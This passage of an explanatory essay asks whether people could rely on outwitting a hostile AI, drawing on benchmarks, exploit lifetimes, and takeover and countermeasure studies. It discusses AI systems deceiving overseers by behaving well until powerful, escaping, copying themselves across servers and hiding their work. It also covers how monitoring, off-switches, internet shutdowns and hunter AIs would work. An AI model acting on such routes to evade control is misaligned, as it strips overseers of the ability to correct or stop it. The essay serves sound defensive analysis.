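The doubling time doesn't seem to have shortened much lately. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at about six and a half months over the whole record, 4.3 months from 2023 on, and just under three months from 2024 on. The November estimate of 3.6 months is well within that range, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because some of the November tasks are new.

The estimated doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons of individual models were much less certain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold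 increases.

METR's time horizons don't measure how long it takes to close a gap. Suppose a payment company needs 60 days to collect disputed charges and ten days of programming to build a fix from them. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the total falls from 70 days to 61. The same speedup would save a much larger share of the time for a game-playing program whose developers know at once that it has lost. METR's tasks also lack an opponent who tries to make the model fail.

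How fast a gap closes also depends on whether a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. It is easy to check whether a repair stops a known trick, but working out what that trick has in common with future ones takes more judgement. KataGo's long trouble with rings suggests that this is the harder part.

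Results in everyday work may also lag behind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, as extrapolated from METR's trend, with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies' tasks differ from METR's, so the ratios don't show that METR measured wrongly, but they are a reason not to estimate a repair time from its chart.

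### Prize money and fixed puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests attracted far more effort over time. In 2020, the first competition offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. In 2024, prizes passed $1 million and 1,430 teams entered. ARC Prize (2024) also knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to the test, and of several large companies with their own projects. The 2026 prizes exceed $2 million, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The closing time fell while the prize money rose a hundredfold, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the change came from better AI and how much from greater effort.

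Some of that effort probably went into practice on very similar puzzles. When the Foundation tested Gemini 3 on version 2, the grids arrived as numbers, and the instructions didn't mention colours or the name of the test. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the test's usual colours for those numbers. The Foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. A developer can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results.

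The makers tried to prevent this in version 3 by making the private games unlike the public ones. In an early trial, software that researchers had designed around a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, so special preparation might not carry over. Targeted practice is therefore a good explanation for part of the progress on version 2 but a weaker one for Astra's result across all the private games.

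Game companies and banks also spend a lot on closing gaps that cost them money, so heavy investment isn't limited to benchmarks. Arimaa, which had a $10,000 prize and few programmers working on it, may be a better guide to gaps that nobody is in a hurry to close.

The puzzles also don't change while a model is working on them. The Foundation responds by making a new version, but slowly. It was already working on version 3 in December 2024 and released it 15 months later, so the puzzle took nearly three times as long to make as it lasted. By contrast, a spammer can respell a word in seconds. The games in version 3 also follow fixed rules, so Astra only has to work them out once. A human opponent who noticed that Astra had understood the game would change tactics.

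Some weaknesses have also survived the years in which AI improved most. Printed patterns still fool new person detectors, and the cyclic weakness in Go outlasted more than a year of training against it. General ability evidently doesn't remove such weaknesses on its own. But developers have put little effort into either problem so far, which may make these weaknesses look harder to fix than they are. The heavy effort put into ARC-AGI has the opposite effect, making its gaps look easy to close.

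### Puzzles wear out faster, exploits may not

Capability gaps are probably closing faster than they used to. The early CAPTCHAs and ARC-AGI tests lasted five years or more, while recent ones lasted about a year at most, even though the two series have different designers and aims. The exact pace is much less certain, because one breakthrough in reasoning may account for much of the change. Still, if a large AI company wants to solve a new puzzle that people find easy and the best models fail, the puzzle will probably last months rather than years.

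People can still make such puzzles. In 2024, ARC Prize suggested that human-level AI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and ARC Prize is working out what its next test should measure. That test may have to move further away from short games with a clear goal.

There is no good evidence that individual exploits are closing faster. An exploit could already stop working within about a day in 2011 and 2017, and that leaves little room for improvement where operators notice failures quickly. Families of exploits matter more, and their record is mixed. Some old gaps closed in two years, while some newer ones are still open after seven.

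Automated attacks such as OpenAI's GPT-Red are the most likely way for this to change, because they produce a wide variety of examples before outsiders find any. OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6 this way, but the published results don't include a test against an attacker retrained on the repaired model, which is the test that KataGo's repairs failed.

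## Can people rely on outwitting an AI as a last line of safety?

Automated attacks such as GPT-Red's let developers fix weaknesses before criminals find them. They also leave people fewer weaknesses to exploit if the system becomes a *hostile AI*, one that works against people and resists their attempts to stop it. Judging by past contests, people would probably find some weakness in a hostile AI, but there is much less reason to expect that they would find it in time, that it would remain usable long enough, or that exploiting it would end the danger. It is therefore sensible to prepare to outwit a hostile AI, but not to rely on being able to do so.

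### Four claims that must all hold

Human ingenuity can serve as a safety backstop only if four claims are true:

1. Highly capable AI systems keep weaknesses that people can exploit.
2. People can find one in time.
3. It stays open long enough for them to use it.
4. Using it stops the harm.

Small doubts about each claim add up. If each has an 80% chance of being true when the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is:

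0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%

The 80% is only an illustration, and the evidence for some of the claims is much better than for others.

There is good evidence that weaknesses in AI systems persist. The Go program KataGo kept losing to ring attacks more than a year after its developer began fixing the problem, and printed patterns have fooled person detectors since 2019. But chess programs have become too strong to beat with any trick people know, at least from an even start.

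The time needed to find a weakness varies widely. The Marines got past the camera system on their first attempt, but finding the ring attack on KataGo took a second program and the equivalent of about 2,000 days of computing on one graphics card.

People could search faster than that in an emergency. The company that trained the hostile system would normally still have a copy to practise on, and 1,000 cards could in principle do 2,000 days of work in two days. That assumes the work divides perfectly and the hostile version hasn't changed since the company made its copy. The search is also easier in Go because every practice game has a clear winner, whereas it may be hard to tell whether a trick would stop a hostile AI.

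A weakness may remain exploitable for a day or for years after people start using it. Human engineers made nearly all the repairs in past contests, and a system that had escaped from its developers would have to manage without them. It might make repairs itself, since AI models are getting better at long software tasks, but retraining could change its goals as well as its skills. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes this as an awkward position for an early hostile AI, which would have to work out in secret how to build a successor that keeps its goals. It might decide this was too risky and flee instead.

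A system that avoids retraining could still keep notes on people's tricks. In the tests of learning during use, notes helped a great deal with familiar tasks but not against an attacker that kept changing its approach. A weakness might therefore remain exploitable for longer in a hostile AI than in a product that engineers maintain, though nobody has measured this.

The exploit also has to defeat the AI. In Go, capturing the ring wins the game, but a Marine who reaches a robot unseen still has to disable it, and other robots may be running the same software. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a hostile AI would quickly copy itself to any servers it had access to. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so people could use the same exploit again. But they would have to find every copy, because any copy they missed could make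 more.

### Where people start ahead

Superhuman skill is less of an advantage when the opponent starts with more resources. The Go player Shin Jin-seo beat the program KataGo when he started with two extra stones, and many people far below world-champion level can compete with a chess program that starts without a rook. In a conflict with a hostile AI, people would start with nearly all the power stations, factories and data centres. They could also do things that a game's rules would forbid, such as switching off the computers.

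In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters. They expect AI to become ever more capable, but they think people can keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They consider games misleading because games reward fast calculation, which matters in few real tasks, and because people can use AI tools themselves outside games.

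Narayanan and Kapoor propose controls that include audits, monitoring and circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a set limit. They would also limit each system's access to what its task requires. An organisation wouldn't normally trust a system with important decisions until it had done well with minor ones. A deceptive system might pass that test by behaving well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine the inside of a system as well as its behaviour.

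This is mainly a reason to think people won't need a last line of safety. Most of these controls work before a system has escaped, so they aren't evidence of how well people would do afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where a hostile system might already control weapons. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that control is enough when a system's goals conflict with people's. A 2026 essay, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, makes many of the same objections.

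Another reason for optimism is that killing everyone would be hard. In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied possible routes to human extinction for RAND, an American research organisation. They found AI-caused extinction possible but extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. They considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes, and pandemics a bigger threat. An AI would also have to run without human maintenance to survive human extinction. Until it could, it would need people to keep the power on, which would give them some leverage over it.

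The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI wouldn't have to hurry once it had control. It could order some people to kill others or to build weapons under a false pretext. A safety backstop has to work before people lose control, so the difficulty of killing everyone is limited comfort. It may give people more time, but it doesn't show that they could use that time to regain control.

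### What past winners had that people might lack

People who beat machines could usually try many times with little at stake. Visitors played the 2017 Dota 2 program more than 1,000 times, for example, and risked only losing a game. Most of the machines also didn't analyze their opponents' play. Libratus, which beat the professionals it played, came closest by using their bets to repair its own strategy.

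In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect people to lose to a *superintelligence* as badly as the best chess players lose to chess programs. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In a story in the book, such an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that people turn to the AI for cures. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to show that a much smarter opponent would have options no person had thought of, not to predict this particular plan.

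The chess comparison fits games where both sides start level and have the same information. Go and handicap chess show that a very strong player can still lose when either condition changes. But the virus story suggests a problem with relying on a head start. Chess organisers decide which pieces to remove, whereas a hostile AI could avoid any contest where people had the advantage.

An AI might also give people only one chance to outwit it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) illustrates this with the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent the lander a software update to protect its battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They could have corrected almost any other software mistake with another update, but this one cut off the channel for sending updates, and NASA never regained contact.

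Yudkowsky is writing about how to make a superintelligence safe in the first place, but countermeasures face a similar problem. People can test a countermeasure on weaker systems or isolated copies, and may learn a lot, but they can't test it on a hostile AI that is free to respond. In the discussion under *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, one participant compares this to raising a dragon. What people learn from the baby dragon has to work the first time on an adult that can burn down the city.

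Another participant answers that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A new setting alone doesn't make failure likely, because that depends on which differences matter. The tests of printed patterns support both sides, since some patterns carried over to new detectors and others didn't, and it wouldn't have been easy to predict which would.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether a hostile AI would face the same problem, since it can't rehearse a real-world takeover either. One compared it to war, where both sides get only one try and the winner just has to make fewer mistakes. This objection is fair and may be the best reason to think people could win a first encounter. But the same reader doubted that a failed takeover would prevent later ones. If people had a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, they would have only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of stopping ten in a row.

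Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI wouldn't need to be smarter than people to defeat them. Using published cost estimates for a system that can do roughly what a person working from a computer can, he estimates that the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, for about a year. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones, so people's head start in resources might shrink quickly.

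Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to unplug servers would make things harder for the AIs, but takes little comfort from it. The AIs could recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or appear to do a company's work while using its computers for something else. He thinks they would mostly behave well and wait. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people start fighting quickly once they see a chance of success.

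His argument assumes that AIs all over the world cooperate against people, and he leaves the question of whether they would to later essays. If most of them stayed on people's side, the numbers would be very different. The point about hiding doesn't depend on that assumption, because people can't respond to even a single hostile AI until they notice it.

A hostile AI may also know about the tricks already. Language models learn from public text, which includes papers and news stories about cardboard boxes, patterned shirts and rings of stones. Knowing about a trick doesn't guarantee that an AI can resist it, as KataGo's trouble with new kinds of ring shows. But people would lose the element of surprise, and some of the tricks worked only because they were unexpected.

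People also have weaknesses that nobody can fix overnight by retraining them. In 2002 Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and tried to talk a person into letting it out. He had two hours of online chat and nothing of value to offer, but at least two people let him out, according to The Spectator. The players lost nothing by opening an imaginary box, so the result is weak evidence about a real one. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But fraudsters don't need to do better than that to succeed. In 2025 they persuaded British account holders to send them over half a billion pounds.

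### RAND's three emergency options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do at short notice, without other countries' agreement, against an AI that had spread around the world. It examines three options that might have global reach.

| Option | How it would work | Main obstacles | Vermeer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
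| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space damage electronics on the ground | Shielded buildings, damage to people's own infrastructure, nuclear retaliation | May not be viable |
| Internet shutdown | Stops copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating | No central switch, and the AI may find other routes | Could contain the AI at best, not remove it |
| Specialised AI programs | Compete with the hostile AI for computers, or hunt it down | Could fail, or escape control themselves | Relatively more promising, but highly speculative |

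A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land would take:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

A metal building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-shielded targets. Nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse. The attack might also destroy the power and communications that people needed for the rest of the fight. It would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

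The easiest part of the internet to target may be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after those servers went down. An AI could also use the numbers directly, since the names exist for people's convenience.

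To stop networks from routing traffic to each other, people would need control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling over 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private lines and satellites would remain. People would then have to remove the AI from every infected computer without using the internet to coordinate.

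The third option would use other AI programs to fight the hostile AI. One kind would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the hostile AI needed. Another would search for the hostile AI and delete it. People could give this hunter entire data centres, while the hostile AI would have to break into one computer after another. Vermeer thinks this advantage might be enough, but he also sees a conflict between making the hunter strong and keeping it under control. If the programs had an emergency off switch, the hostile AI might discover it and use it to shut them down. The hunter might also join the hostile AI if Karnofsky's assumption were right.

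Vermeer's findings apply to an AI that has already spread, so they leave open whether people could stop a hostile AI earlier. He deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting the power to a data centre, which he considers better than a pulse when people can identify specific targets. His findings make it much more important to act before an AI spreads.

### A response that takes ten days

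Suppose people know which data centres a hostile AI is running in and plan to cut the power to all of them at once. Preparing takes ten days, and the AI will move if it notices. The people have a trick that hides the preparations. When a trick stops working, they need ten days to find another.

With L as the trick's average lifetime and D as the ten days of searching, L ÷ (L + D) is the chance that they have a working trick when preparations begin. But the trick must also go on working for all ten days of preparation. If it is equally likely to fail on any day, the chance that both conditions hold is:

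L ÷ (L + D) × e^(−T ÷ L)

where T is the number of days the response takes and e is about 2.718.

| | Trick lasts 30 days on average | Trick lasts 2 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| A trick is working when preparations begin | 75% | 17% |
| It then lasts another ten days | 72% | 0.7% |
| Both | 54% | 0.1% |
| Both, if preparations take only one day | 73% | 10% |
| Preparations take one day, and an unused trick is ready | 97% | 61% |

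With a trick that lasts two days, the ten-day plan succeeds about once in 900 attempts. Shortening the preparations to a day and keeping a trick in reserve raises its chance of success to 61%, even though the trick lasts no longer. But a last line of safety that fails almost four times in ten would still be alarming.

People could also use several short-lived tricks in turn. If each lasted exactly two days and they could switch without a pause, they would need five to cover ten days. But if every repair also stopped half of the unused tricks, they would have to start with 31. After the first repair, 15 of the remaining 30 would still work, then 7 of 14, 3 of 6 and 1 of 2. Five tricks that exploit unrelated weaknesses could therefore be as useful as 31 similar ones.

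Ten days is not an unreasonably slow response. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. According to RAND's full report, they did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second turn, about a week later in game time. The organisers chose that interval, so it doesn't measure how long a real investigation would take. But identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, and people can't tell which tricks to try until they have done it.

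### What would make the reserve more dependable?

People could keep a stock of exploits secret, much as Facebook and Riot hide how their defences work. But somebody would have to leave those weaknesses unrepaired in products that millions of people use. Criminals can also use ways around a model's safety filters, for instance, so developers have good reason to block them.

Secret exploits may also stop working without anyone noticing, because the next version of the model may no longer have the weakness. Testing them regularly would reduce that risk but make a leak more likely. The exploits may not stay secret for long anyway, since automated searches could find the same weaknesses.

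Rehearsal mainly shortens the response time, which made a large difference in the ten-day example. The people who would have to cut the power can find out beforehand who may give the order, which buildings it covers and how to reach one another if the internet is down. Vermeer recommends planning with other governments and companies before a crisis, so they can act quickly and locally instead of leaving one country to attempt something drastic. Small exercises mostly take staff time. But a realistic test of an internet shutdown would cause some of the same damage as a real one, so the most extreme measures would probably remain untested.

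Physical countermeasures depend least on the AI making a mistake. A data centre without electricity can't run a model, however clever the model is. But somebody has to install the switches, guard them and have the legal authority to use them. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments should build an "off-switch" in advance, according to openparliament.ca. He means more than a power switch, and includes the technical means and institutions to enforce strict limits on AI development if governments decide to impose them. This also requires international agreement, because a switch in one country can't shut down a data centre in another.

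Society can also make itself harder to harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recommend AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They are mainly concerned with people who misuse AI, but these measures would also help against a hostile AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* similarly argues that stopping a superintelligence when it tries to do harm would protect people whether the AI was acting for itself or for a criminal.

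Kapoor and Narayanan object to relying on tight control over who can have powerful AI, because one technical breakthrough could defeat it. A last line of safety that depends on a single exploit against an AI has the same problem. Spreading protection across society avoids this problem but requires many agencies and companies to do their part, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's efforts so far underwhelming.

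Hospitals, banks and water companies would also have to keep working while their AI systems were off, which means paying for spare equipment and staff who can do the work by hand. The less prepared they are, the more harm a false alarm would do, and the longer officials would hesitate before cutting the power in a real emergency.
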